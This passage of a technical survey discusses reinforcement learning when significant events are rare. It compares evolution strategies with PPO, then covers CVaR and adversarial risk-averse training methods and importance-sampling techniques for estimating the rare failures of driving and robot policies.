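Ecoffet and colleagues compared a policy gradient method with an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies instead of single actions. An evolution strategy makes random changes to the policy's parameters, runs each variant, and shifts the search towards the variants with the highest returns. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) describes this as black-box optimisation, since the search needs only the parameters and the returns. The experiment used CMA-ES, which also learns which combinations of changes have worked. It tested 14 variants at a time, for one episode each, and searched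 over 34 parameters, including dummies added only to make the search as large as the policy gradient method's.

The policy gradient method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is related to TRPO and also limits the size of each update. It trained a small network with 33 parameters and a large one with 133,894.

The experimenters ran each method 24 times at p = 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. *Policy search with rare significant events* (Ecoffet, Fontbonne and colleagues, 2022), the longer version of the study, tested the final policies over 1,000 further episodes. At p = 1, the median returns were 47.6 for CMA-ES, 47.0 for PPO with the large network and 45.6 for PPO with the small one. CMA-ES was slightly less reliable, since four of its runs ended below 40.

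At p = 0.1, the average performance was 46.2 for CMA-ES, 35.7 for the large network and 24.9 for the small one. The small network's average is about what an agent earns by accepting any partner, and many of the small networks had learned to do so. CMA-ES still invested about 10 and waited for partners who did the same.

### What rarity does to each method

When a candidate refuses to cooperate, the agent's choice has no effect, but a policy gradient method still adjusts the probability of that choice based on the reward at the end of the episode. These adjustments cancel on average but add noise to any one batch. Meeting the same number of willing partners takes ten times as many steps at p = 0.1 as at p = 1. If every step adds equal and independent noise, the total noise grows by a factor of √10 (about 3.2), while the useful signal stays the same.

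CMA-ES uses only the total reward of an episode, and a refused offer adds zero to it. Episodes at p = 0.1 are also ten times longer than at p = 1, so a given policy has almost the same distribution of returns in both cases. The search problem is therefore practically the same at every level of rarity, and CMA-ES is insensitive to rarity largely because of the rule that sets the episode length. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the evaluation must be long enough to sample all relevant partners. With a fixed limit of 100 steps and p = 0.1, the demanding agent would find one of its two acceptable kinds of partner in only 48% of episodes.

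An evolution strategy has no such protection when θ is sampled at random once per episode. With 14 variants and the half-cheetah's 2% event, 75% of generations would contain no rare episode (0.98¹⁴). In the rest, a variant might rank first only because it met the rare event. CMA-ES also uses only the ranking of the variants, so ranking first with a bonus of 220,000 points would have the same effect as ranking first by any other margin.

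Each run lasted 200,000 episodes at every value of p, but the limit on steps per episode was 100 at p = 1 and 1,000 at p = 0.1. A good policy needs about 16 steps to find a partner in the first case and 155 in the second. CMA-ES learns about as well per episode when partners are rare, but the episodes are longer, so it needs about ten times as many steps. On a physical robot, this would take about ten times as long.

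The batches also differed. CMA-ES updated after every 14 episodes, while PPO updated after every 4,000 steps, which contain 4,000 willing partners at p = 1 but about 400 at p = 0.1. PPO therefore made more updates at p = 0.1, each with less information. Ecoffet and colleagues found that batch size had little effect on PPO, which counts against the difference in batches as the main explanation, but the most direct test would be a batch ten times larger at p = 0.1. The 2021 version limits its conclusion about gradient methods to PPO, and the experiment doesn't support a wider one.

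Evolution strategies have since become an alternative for training language models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) uses one to train all the parameters of multibillion-parameter models, partly because gradient estimates are noisy when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares an evolution strategy with GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Both methods rescale rewards by their spread, so a larger bonus does not by itself produce a larger update.

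Judging whole episodes also has a drawback. In *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (2026), an agent operates phone apps, where one wrong action can decide the result. A variant that corrects this action may still fail by chance at other steps, and the search then gives it no credit for the correction. The paper therefore compares individual actions across the whole population, which recovers some of the detail that an evolution strategy normally discards.

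### Missed gains and missed losses

For J, a missed gain is as bad as a loss of the same size and probability. The two differ in how easily anyone notices them. Reversing the earlier two-policy example shows this. A safe policy now always returns 100, while a bold one returns 90 in ordinary conditions and 50,000 with probability 0.001. The expected return of the bold policy is

0.999 × 90 + 0.001 × 50,000 = 139.9.

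In a trial of 100 episodes, the bold policy has about a 90% chance of looking 10 points worse than the safe policy. If the designer then deploys the safe policy, it returns 100 every time, so even a million episodes would not show that it gives up an average of 39.9 points per episode.

When the rare event is a disaster, the designer's mistake eventually becomes visible. The original fast policy would crash about a thousand times in a million episodes, and someone would investigate. The naïve ant's average return fell below −1,600, a clear sign of trouble. The naïve half-cheetah showed no such sign. Its return was steady at about 1,071 and it ran at almost exactly the usual target speed, although FPO's policy earned five times as much.

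The rule of three does not help with missed gains. Three thousand episodes without a windfall limit the windfall rate only for the policy that ran them, and if that policy never runs fast, the episodes don't show what running fast would have earned. To find a missed gain, the experimenter has to try different behaviour in the rare setting, which is easiest in a simulator that can set θ. Missed gains aren't always harder to detect than losses, since a log that records the higher target would show the missed bonus, and some losses, such as slow wear, are also hard to see.

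### How a rare event differs from a sparse reward

A reward is sparse if the agent rarely earns it, usually because it has not yet learned how. A robot arm that gets a point only for touching a target may never touch it by accident. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish sparse rewards from other rare rewards by what causes the rarity. Willing partners eventually turn up whatever the agent does, while a sparse reward depends on the agent's policy and may never come.

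*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter language model to repair real software bugs. Rewards were sparse because only about 5% of the model's attempts passed any test. In nearly every group of attempts, all received zero reward, so there were no differences in reward for the policy gradient to use. Changes that made training more stable did not produce more successes.

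In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested how many successes a model needs to learn a rare action. They trained small language models on puzzles in which the right action was rare. Each run learned the action everywhere or not at all, and the outcome could be predicted from the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action succeeded. At about 35 such groups, a run was as likely to learn the action as not. If one success is enough for a group to count, the success rate is 0.001 and each group has 16 attempts, a run needs about 2,200 groups in total to expect 35 that count.

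*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* gives a signal-to-noise bound of √ε, where ε is the model's own success rate when the reward is pass or fail. If training raises that rate from 1% to 25%, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so early successes make later learning easier. But the probability of a significant rare event does not change as the agent becomes more skilled.

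The half-cheetah gets the bonus only if the target happens to be 4 and the robot can run that fast. Setting θ in the simulator removes the dependence on chance, but the robot still has to learn to run.

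## Training on the worst outcomes instead of the average

The methods described so far look for the policy with the highest average return, J. This is arguably the wrong goal when a rare outcome is catastrophic, because someone who runs a policy only a few times, or who could not recover from the first disaster, cannot count on getting the average. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a betting game. A player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets in a row, winning each with probability 0.8. Staking everything each time gives the highest average, about 268 tokens, but the player ends with 1,024 tokens in 26% of games and nothing in the other 74%.

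### The average, the tail and the worst case

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over a stated worst fraction α of outcomes. If q_x is the x-quantile (the lowest return z for which the chance of getting z or less is at least x), then

CVaR_α = (1/α) · ∫ q_x dx, with x running from 0 to α.

In the two-policy example, the worst 5% of the fast policy's episodes include the 0.1% in which the event strikes and 4.9% in which nothing happens. Its CVaR is therefore

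[0.001 × (−50,000) + 0.049 × 100] / 0.05 = −902,

while the slow policy's is 90. (Many papers define CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below q_α. The two definitions agree for continuous returns, but here q_α is 100, so the shorter one would include every episode and give 49.9.)

| Goal | Fast policy | Slow policy | Slow policy is better if the event is more common than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 49.9 | 90 | 1 in 5,010 |
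| CVaR, worst 5% | −902 | 90 | 1 in 100,200 |
| Single worst case | −50,000 | 90 | never |

The slow policy is best under all three goals at the example's event rate of 1 in 1,000. When the event is rarer, the best policy depends on the goal. At 1 in 10,000, a risk-neutral learner should go fast, but a learner that maximises CVaR should go slow.

CVaR is also the lowest average an opponent could cause by changing the probabilities of outcomes, if it can multiply each one by at most 1/α. With α = 5% the limit is 20, so the opponent raises the event's probability from 0.001 to 0.02, and the average is again 0.02 × (−50,000) + 0.98 × 100 = −902. With a limit of 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and with no limit it is the worst case.

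The case for training on the average outcome is that it maximises total reward over many episodes, and Paul and colleagues note that it already rewards a policy for avoiding rare collisions. A designer who thinks a crash deserves more weight can raise its penalty and still train on the average.

CVaR suits someone who expects few runs or cannot absorb a large loss. It also suits someone who doubts p(θ), since maximising CVaR at 5% protects against an event being up to 20 times as common as assumed. However, CVaR excludes rare gains. In the earlier example, the bold policy returns 90 and occasionally 50,000. Its CVaR is 90 and the safe policy's is 100, so a CVaR learner would choose the safe policy despite its lower average.

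Optimizing for the worst case requires no probabilities, which helps when nobody knows them or when a real attacker chooses the conditions. The drawback is that an event counts no matter how improbable it is. If the event struck once in a billion episodes, this standard would still favor the slow policy, even though that policy would average nearly 10 points less per episode.

Training can also maximise the average return while keeping the CVaR of a separate cost below a limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses this kind of constraint, among others.

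### A new goal does not supply the missing event

Training on the worst outcomes instead of the average does not change the chance of a misleading batch. A batch of 100 episodes of the fast policy still misses the event about 90% of the time. The five worst episodes then all return 100, so the estimated CVaR is 100 and the fast policy looks better than the slow one. If the batch contains one event, the estimate is (−50,000 + 4 × 100)/5 = −9,920. Both estimates are far from the true value of −902.

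The estimate also becomes noisier. Its standard error for 100 episodes is about 3,160, 20 times that of the average, so the same precision takes 400 times as many episodes. But the gap between the two policies grows about 25 times, from 40 points to 992, so choosing between them is no harder.

Learning from the worst outcomes wastes most of the data. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* shows that if a method estimates the gradient of CVaR from N episodes, only about αN of them contribute. At α = 5%, that is about 20 episodes in a batch of 400.

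*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives upper bounds on the number of samples needed. These grow with 1/α², so halving the tail quadruples the bound. They apply to recursive CVaR, which measures risk at every step instead of once for the whole episode. Mead and colleagues warn that this step-by-step version is hard to interpret and can lead to behaviour that is too cautious or too optimistic.

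### EPOpt and robots with varied bodies

EPOpt (ensemble policy optimisation) trains one policy on many versions of a simulator. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (*EPOpt*, 2016) designed it because policies trained on a single simulated robot often fail when the real robot is slightly different. In each iteration, EPOpt draws 240 settings of the simulator parameters θ, such as body mass and ground friction, and runs one episode under each. It passes only the episodes with the lowest returns to TRPO. If it keeps the worst 10%, TRPO learns from 24 episodes.

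Starting with a small tail made learning unstable. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that punishing bad episodes too early restricts the exploration needed to find good ones. For the comparison below, they therefore used all episodes for the first 100 iterations and only the chosen tail for the next 100.

The main test used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its torso mass varied between 3 and 9 around a mean of 6, and the friction, joint damping and joint inertia also varied. The experimenters then tested the trained policies on a grid of different bodies and surfaces.

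| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average body | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Varied bodies, all episodes | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Varied bodies, worst 50% | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Varied bodies, worst 10% | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Varied bodies, worst 5% | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Most of the gain in the mean comes from varying the bodies. Training on the worst 10% then lowers the mean by 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile, a worthwhile tradeoff if reliability matters. Training on the worst 5% lowers the mean further with little added benefit, perhaps because it leaves only 12 episodes per batch.

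The policy also worked under some variations that were absent from training. When every training robot had a mass of 6 and only the other properties varied, the policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though the range was narrower than when mass also varied in training.

Unusually heavy and light robots turn up in almost every batch of 240 episodes, so none of this involves a significant rare event. EPOpt selects episodes after running them, so it can increase an event's influence on training but not its frequency. An event with a probability of 0.001 per episode would be absent from 79% of batches.

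Paul and colleagues make the related objection that if the goal is to improve average performance, EPOpt has to keep all episodes, which reduces it to naïve training on randomly drawn simulators.

### An opponent that applies forces

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains an agent without a list of simulator settings. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, 2017) argue that nobody can list every way a simulator differs from the world, but that many differences act like extra forces. High friction, for example, resembles a push against the direction of motion. They therefore train a second policy, the opponent, to push the robot at chosen points, such as the hopper's foot. The opponent's reward is the negative of the agent's. They train the two policies in turn with TRPO, keeping one fixed while the other improves.

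Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per method on each task. Without disturbances, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on the half-cheetah and 5,854 on a two-legged walker, compared with 5,093 and 5,418 for ordinary TRPO. On the other three tasks, RARL's best policy matched TRPO's or scored about 1% lower. RARL policies also held up better when the experimenters changed the robot's mass or the friction. This is better evidence of robustness than their success against newly trained opponents, because the opponent in training could apply forces but not change mass or friction.

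The opponent's reward does not depend on how likely a disturbance is. In the two-policy example, an opponent that could trigger the rare event would do so in every episode, so the agent would learn to go slow whether the event's true probability was one in a thousand or one in a billion. Adversarial training can therefore prepare an agent for events that almost never happen while making it perform worse in ordinary conditions.

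The opponent is limited only by the force available to it. Pinto and colleagues treat this force as a substitute for α, since a stronger opponent pushes training towards a lower percentile of returns. They warn that too much force leads to "very biased sampling" and unstable learning, and that an unreasonably strong opponent can make the task impossible. No formula converts force into a percentile, and Mead and colleagues object that the resulting risk aversion is hard to quantify. Paul and colleagues add that setting the right level of challenge takes considerable prior knowledge, and that Pinto and colleagues did not test the method on significant rare events.

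According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the opponent can also learn faster than the agent, which makes its disturbances too aggressive. The paper replaces the opponent's objective with a ratio: the accumulated cost to the agent divided by the accumulated square of the disturbance. A disturbance twice as strong must then cause four times the cost to score equally well. This discourages the opponent from relying on strength alone, but the agent still doesn't learn how often to expect a disturbance.

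### The guarded maze

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) found that training on bad episodes can also keep an agent from learning good strategies. In the paper's guarded maze, an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32 points. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes a random number of points, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The long route avoids the guard.

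Crossing the zone loses an average of 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points, fewer than the extra steps of the long route, so the short route has the higher J. In the worst 5% of short-route episodes, the guard is present and the penalty is in the top quarter of its distribution (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). The penalty in that quarter averages 32 × (1 + ln 4), or about 76 points, so the long route is clearly better for CVaR at 5%.

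The researchers trained each method on 400 episodes per update for 250 updates.

| Method | Mean return | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR, the new method | 2 | −7 |

The ordinary method took the short route, which was the right choice for the objective it was given. The standard CVaR method improved the worst outcomes only by producing an agent that avoided the guard and never reached the target. That agent lost the full 32 points every time.

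About 10% of episodes took the long route early in training, and the share later rose to as much as 50%. But the CVaR method learns from the 20 worst episodes in each batch, and these never included a successful one. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success.

Learning then stopped. Each of the worst episodes affects the gradient in proportion to R − q, where R is its return and q is the estimated 5% quantile of the batch. After about ten updates, the worst 20 episodes in most batches all had a return of −32. Since q was also −32, R − q was zero for all of them, which made the gradient zero.

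Suppose that a share β of the policy's episodes have the same lowest return, with β larger than α. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping within n updates of N episodes each is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

For β = 25%, α = 5% and N = 400, the bound is about one in 80 million even after a million updates. In the maze, β reached 90%. The bound shrinks as N grows, so a larger batch doesn't help. In the ant's problem, by contrast, larger batches would probably have included the missing damage.

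The failure occurs outside policy gradients too. A method that learns the whole distribution of returns and then chooses actions based on its lower part also ended at −32.

### Hard conditions and good strategies

An episode can go badly because the conditions were hard or because the agent acted poorly. CeSoR, short for cross-entropy soft-risk optimisation, tries to separate the two, so that the agent practises in hard conditions but still learns from whatever succeeds there. The experimenter must be able to control some of the conditions. In the maze, θ is the guard's presence and payment, and q(θ) has two adjustable parameters, the probability of a guard and the average payment. Each update has four steps:

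1. Run 80 of the 400 episodes under p(θ) and the other 320 under q(θ).
2. Give each episode from q(θ) the weight p/q, but keep it between 1/5 and 5.
3. Move q(θ) towards the conditions of the worst episodes, using the cross-entropy method.
4. Update the policy on the worst fraction α′ of episodes, where α′ falls from 1 to α over the first 80% of training.

The last step, soft risk, lets the agent see the successful long route before training narrows to the tail. The episodes drawn from p(θ) continue to cover the whole range of conditions, in case other conditions become dangerous as the policy changes.

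Greenberg and colleagues also tested each half of the method alone. Without soft risk, the agent remained blind to success. Without the altered sampling, it encountered the long route but still learned to take the short one. By the time α′ was low enough to discourage the short route, the agent had stopped trying the long one.

The paper explains that the altered sampling keeps the agent cautious while α′ is high. Exact weights would prevent this, because they leave the expected gradient nearly the same with or without the altered sampling. The benefit must then come from less noise or from the limits on the weights. For example, the limits raise a true weight of 0.05 to 0.2, so a severe payment in that episode counts four times as much as it should. The paper does not test these explanations separately.

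Two further tests are closer to practice, and both use the worst 1% of episodes. In a driving game, a car follows an erratic leader that has a 0.002 probability of braking hard at each of 20 decisions, which happens in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR had a 28% lower CVaR cost than the other methods. It kept a larger distance from the leader and avoided the collisions that the risk-neutral driver occasionally had. The standard CVaR method did worse than the risk-neutral driver even on CVaR.

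In the other test, an agent allocates computer servers, and demand suddenly doubles about once in 72 episodes. The risk-neutral policy normally ran four servers, CeSoR five and the standard CVaR method eight. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44% lower than the risk-neutral policy's, while its average cost was only 7% higher.

In all three tests, the dangerous event is more common than the tail that the method trains on. Even the surge in demand would occur five or six times in a natural batch of 400. The cross-entropy method can move gradually from moderate payments to extreme ones, but an event that either happens or doesn't has no intermediate values to move through. If such an event were much rarer, CeSoR, like OFFER, would have to wait for it to occur once.

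### Using the episodes that CVaR training discards

Mead and colleagues' return capping method needs no control over θ. It keeps every episode but lowers any return above a cap C to C, then maximises the average. They prove that a policy that maximises this capped average also maximises CVaR if C equals the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy's returns. The worst fraction α of episodes contributes at most α times the highest achievable CVaR to the capped average, and the rest contribute at most (1 − α) · C. The best CVaR policy reaches both limits, so any policy with an equally high capped average must also have the highest CVaR.

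In the two-policy example, the right cap is 90. The fast policy's capped average is 0.999 × 90 − 0.001 × 50,000 = 39.9, compared with 90 for the slow policy. In a batch without the event, both policies score 90, so training at least doesn't favor the fast one.

In practice the right cap is unknown, so the method gradually moves its cap towards the α-quantile of returns in recent batches. If the agent usually goes fast and the event does not occur, the cap rises towards 100 and going fast again looks better than it is. Mead and colleagues report consistently better results than their baselines. Return capping makes better use of the sampled episodes, but it cannot add an event that is missing from them.

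*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) also aims to improve the sample efficiency of CVaR training, and notes that research often overlooks the vanishing gradient by assuming continuous rewards. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) observes that caution may require different actions in only a few places. In its version of the guarded maze, the cautious agent only has to choose differently at the start, and can then follow the risk-neutral policy to the target. The method therefore mixes a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one and learns where to depart from the risk-neutral policy. Mead and colleagues point out that this helps most when the cautious and risk-neutral policies agree over large regions. In the two-policy example they never agree, because the cautious agent has to go slowly the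 whole way.

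## Finding the rare failures of trained driving systems

Someone should test a trained policy before relying on it, whether it was trained for the average or for the worst outcomes. The test usually estimates how likely the fixed policy is to fail, for instance by crashing. This probability is the expected return J when a run with a failure has return 1 and any other run has return 0.

### What a clean test record leaves open

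Drivers in the United States crash about 1.9 times per million miles on average, according to *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a similar figure of 2.1 per million miles, based on federal data for 6.7 million police-reported crashes over 3.2 trillion miles.

Suppose a developer tests a car on 10,000 trips of 25 kilometres, or about 155,000 miles. A car as safe as the average driver would have about a 74% chance of finishing them all without a crash, and a car that crashes three times as often would have about a 41% chance. By the rule of three, a test with no crashes shows, with 95% confidence, only that the car's crash rate is below about 19 per million miles, which is ten times the average driver's rate.

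Ordinary tests also stop distinguishing between good policies. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared 50 versions of a simulated humanoid robot that had to stand without falling. In ordinary testing, 36 of them never fell, so the test could not rank those 36.

### Treating the environment as an opponent

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents accelerated policy evaluation (APE), which treats chance events in the environment, such as a nearby driver's actions, as an opponent's moves. The opponent learns to make failures common, and weighting by p/q recovers their true probability.

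Unlike the opponent in robust adversarial training, this one takes the natural probabilities into account. Let V(s) be the probability of eventual failure from state s, and let p(e|s) be the natural probability of the environment's move e, which leads to state s′. The opponent should then choose e with probability

q(e|s) = p(e|s) · V(s′) / V(s),

where V(s′) is 1 if the failure has just occurred.

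For example, suppose another driver has a 1% chance of cutting across the car's path. If this happens, the car crashes 30% of the time, and otherwise 0.1% of the time. The overall failure probability is

V(s) = 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00399.

The opponent should therefore cut across in 0.003/0.00399, or about 75%, of episodes. The weight is about 0.0133 when it does and 3.99 when it doesn't. Since 0.0133 × 0.3 and 3.99 × 0.001 both equal 0.00399, the estimate is correct whichever move the opponent makes, and it has no variance.

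V is unknown at first, so APE learns it with the same kind of weighted update as REASA and adjusts the opponent as the estimate improves. Unlike REASA, APE requires only a definition of failure, and it can change the probability of every move. It can therefore find a series of moves that leads to a crash even if no single move looks dangerous. The experimenter still has to know the moves' natural probabilities. For large problems, APE estimates V with a Gaussian process and represents q with a neural network, but the convergence proof covers only the version that stores its values in a table.

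In two of the tests, a car turns left at an intersection with one other vehicle. The tested policy only follows its lane at constant speed. In the third test, random errors disturb the controls of a simulated moon lander. The table gives average estimates over five runs, calculated from the published true rates and biases.

| Test | True failure probability | APE | Cross-entropy method | Plain sampling |
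|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, common crashes | 6.34% | 6.27% | 0% | 6.57% |
| Intersection, rare crashes | 1.7 per million | 2.8 per million | 0 | 0 |
| Moon lander | 0.130% | 0.128% | 0.013% | 0.138% |

APE's advantage is clearest when crashes are rare. Its estimate stabilised within about 1,000 episodes, while plain sampling would need about 1.76 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. But APE's average estimate was about 60% too high, and Xu and colleagues had to start the opponent with a wider range of behaviour than real drivers show so that it would cause some crashes early on.

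The cross-entropy method caused crashes more often than APE in both intersection tests, but its reported estimates rounded to zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on only some of the ways to crash. If a simulated driver causes crashes through behaviour that is extremely rare on real roads, those crashes have tiny weights and add almost nothing to the estimate. A high crash rate in a test therefore doesn't prove that the test covers the crashes that contribute most to the estimate.

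By the study's combined measure of bias and spread, the cross-entropy method even did better than APE on the rare crashes, with an error of 1.7 per million against 3.1. A method that always reports zero can never be wrong by more than the true rate, so this measure can favour the most dangerous kind of mistake. (APE's published spread is identical to its average estimate in two of the three tests, which may be an error in the table.)

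### A pendulum that can fall either way

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of underestimate in a simpler system, where a controller balances a pendulum for 20 steps while random pushes disturb it. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. The failure probability is 2.53 × 10⁻⁵ when the pushes come in five fixed sizes and 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ when they can have any size.

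A neural network learns which pushes to apply in each state. Because real falls are so rare, training first counts the worst fraction of each batch as failures, then tightens this definition until only real falls count. Corso and colleagues tried two ways of training the network, one similar to policy gradients and one based on estimated values. They also tried using several networks at once, each with its own distribution q. Each simulated run then trains only the network most likely to have produced it, so one network can specialise in falls to the left and another in falls to the right. The weight of a run is its natural probability divided by its average probability under all the networks.

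The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true rate, over ten trials with 50,000 samples each.

| Method | Fixed sizes, one q | Fixed sizes, four q | Any size, one q | Any size, two q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 22% | 11% | 51% | 10% |
| Value-based | 43% | 37% | 56% | 30% |
| Cross-entropy | 51% | 52% | 52% | 25% |
| Plain sampling | 99% | – | 103% | – |

With pushes of any size and a single q, the policy gradient version estimated about half the true rate because it found only one of the two directions of falling. Its error varied by only about 2 percentage points between trials, so repeating the test would have given almost the same wrong answer each time.

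The cause is the shape of q. When pushes can be any size, each network uses a bell curve, which has only one peak. To cover both directions from an upright position, the curve would have to be centred on weak pushes, which leave the pendulum standing. When pushes have fixed sizes, one network can give a high probability to strong pushes in both directions, so another network is less necessary.

Importance sampling is unbiased here, because a bell curve gives some probability to every push, but almost every individual test can still give a precise estimate that is too low. Suppose falls to the left and to the right each have a natural probability of 10⁻⁵, and q produces left falls in half of all episodes but right falls only once in a billion. In 50,000 episodes, there is a 99.995% chance of seeing no right falls, in which case the estimate is about 10⁻⁵, half the true value, with a standard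 error of less than 1%. In the remaining cases, a single right fall has a weight of 10,000 and raises the estimate to 0.2.

Two networks are enough for a pendulum because it can fall in only two directions, but nobody knows how many kinds of crash a car can have. Corso and colleagues also report that both of their methods failed in early experiments with many simultaneous disturbances. Even the 10% errors in the table are hard to interpret, because the "true" rates are uncertain by about 10%. Those rates come from five million plain samples, which would contain only about 100 to 130 falls.

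One remedy is to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability instead of a single estimate. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) found the same undetected underestimation when its search missed part of the failure region. Its method draws an outer boundary around the region where failures might occur and estimates the probability of everything inside. The result may be too high, but it doesn't depend on finding every failure, provided the boundary encloses them all.

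### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

Corso and colleagues could start with near-falls because the simulator measured how close the pendulum came to falling. Uesato and colleagues considered tests that show only whether a failure occurred. Their humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, far too rarely to learn what makes a situation dangerous.

They therefore used data from earlier in training, when the agent was worse and failed more often. They trained a neural network on these episodes to predict f(θ), the probability of failure in setting θ, with the stage of training as an additional input. For the humanoid, θ is the starting pose. In a second task, driving a simulated racing car, θ is the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall counts as a failure.

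To find a failure, the method draws many settings from p(θ), runs the agent in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. To estimate the failure probability, it samples settings in proportion to p(θ) · √f(θ) and weights the results. It uses √f(θ), the root mean square of a pass-or-fail result, where OFFER's rule uses the size of the gradient.

| Goal | Method | Episodes for the racing car | Episodes for the humanoid |
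|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median agent) | Plain testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| | With predicted risks | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the probability within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | Plain testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| | With predicted risks | 750 | 15,000 |

Across individual agents, the median saving for finding a failure was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The savings for estimating the failure probability were much smaller, at 14-fold and 34-fold. A search can stop at the first failure in any setting, but an estimate has to account for every kind of failure that contributes much to the probability, including those in settings that look fairly safe.

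The number of failures that a search finds is therefore a poor measure of risk. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 test scenarios in which only four were distinct, and the other 48 differed from these only in objects irrelevant to how the car should drive. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that methods for finding individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. These searches are still useful to developers, who can fix a fault without knowing how often it would occur.

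Uesato and colleagues argue that the speed of their estimates shows good coverage, since badly undersampling one kind of failure would greatly increase the variance. That is true over many repetitions, but the pendulum example shows that a limited number of trials may not reveal this increase. They also compared their estimates with long runs of plain testing, which is stronger evidence. However, they accepted estimates within a factor of 3, so an estimate that missed half of all failures would still pass. They report that the results are not very sensitive to this threshold.

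The method also assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If late training introduces a new weakness, the predicted risks may steer the test away from it. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain testing alongside the guided test and using the estimate from plain testing if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes, but it doesn't help with failures too rare for plain testing to find.

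### Testing a car in simulated traffic

Feng and colleagues used trained opponents to test driving systems in traffic. Most simulated vehicles behave like real drivers, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move with a learned probability.

Ordinary deep reinforcement learning could not learn when to make such moves, because almost all of its data came from moments when no crash was near. Feng and colleagues' method, dense deep reinforcement learning, deletes these moments from the training data and connects the critical ones directly. In one example, it removed 99.3% of the time steps and learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary method made no progress.

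Changing the traffic only at critical moments also keeps the product of the weights more stable over long episodes, because nearly every weight is 1. On simulated 25-kilometre trips, the method skipped 99.76% of the steps.

| Test | Plain testing | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million tests | 91,000 tests | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million tests | 1,800 tests | 940 |
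| Physical highway track | 25 million tests | 156 tests | about 160,000 |
| Physical urban track | 21 million tests | 117 tests | about 180,000 |

These are the numbers of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. On the tracks, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware reacted to virtual traffic. The large speed-ups on the tracks were worked out from calculated figures for plain testing, because nobody drove 25 million physical tests for comparison.

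In the 400-metre test, the trained traffic raised the crash rate from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³ per test, a 20,000-fold increase, but reduced the number of tests needed only 2,100-fold. If all crashes had carried the same weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough. The weights varied, so the method needed almost ten times as many.

One variant had the same problem as the cross-entropy method. When the traffic learned from episodes generated by its own current policy, it caused more and more crashes during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy.

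The study describes its estimates as unbiased, meaning that on average they match those from plain testing in the same simulator. It mainly varied the behaviour of other vehicles and the layout of the road, so it doesn't cover, for example, crashes in heavy rain.

### Simulated validation in 2025 and 2026

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make simulated crash rates more realistic by giving simulated drivers a small probability of briefly overlooking a neighbouring vehicle. The probabilities of different errors are then adjusted until the mix of simulated crashes matches real statistics, because driving data contain too few crashes to set the rates directly. But matching these statistics does not guarantee that each simulated crash has a realistic cause, and a driverless car may be vulnerable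 in different situations from a human driver.

The search for dangerous moves relies on a similar assumption. To judge whether a move is likely to cause a crash, Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving in place of the tested car. In principle, the weights correct for errors in this model. But if the car fails where a human would cope easily, the test may rarely include that situation, and the estimate will probably be too low.

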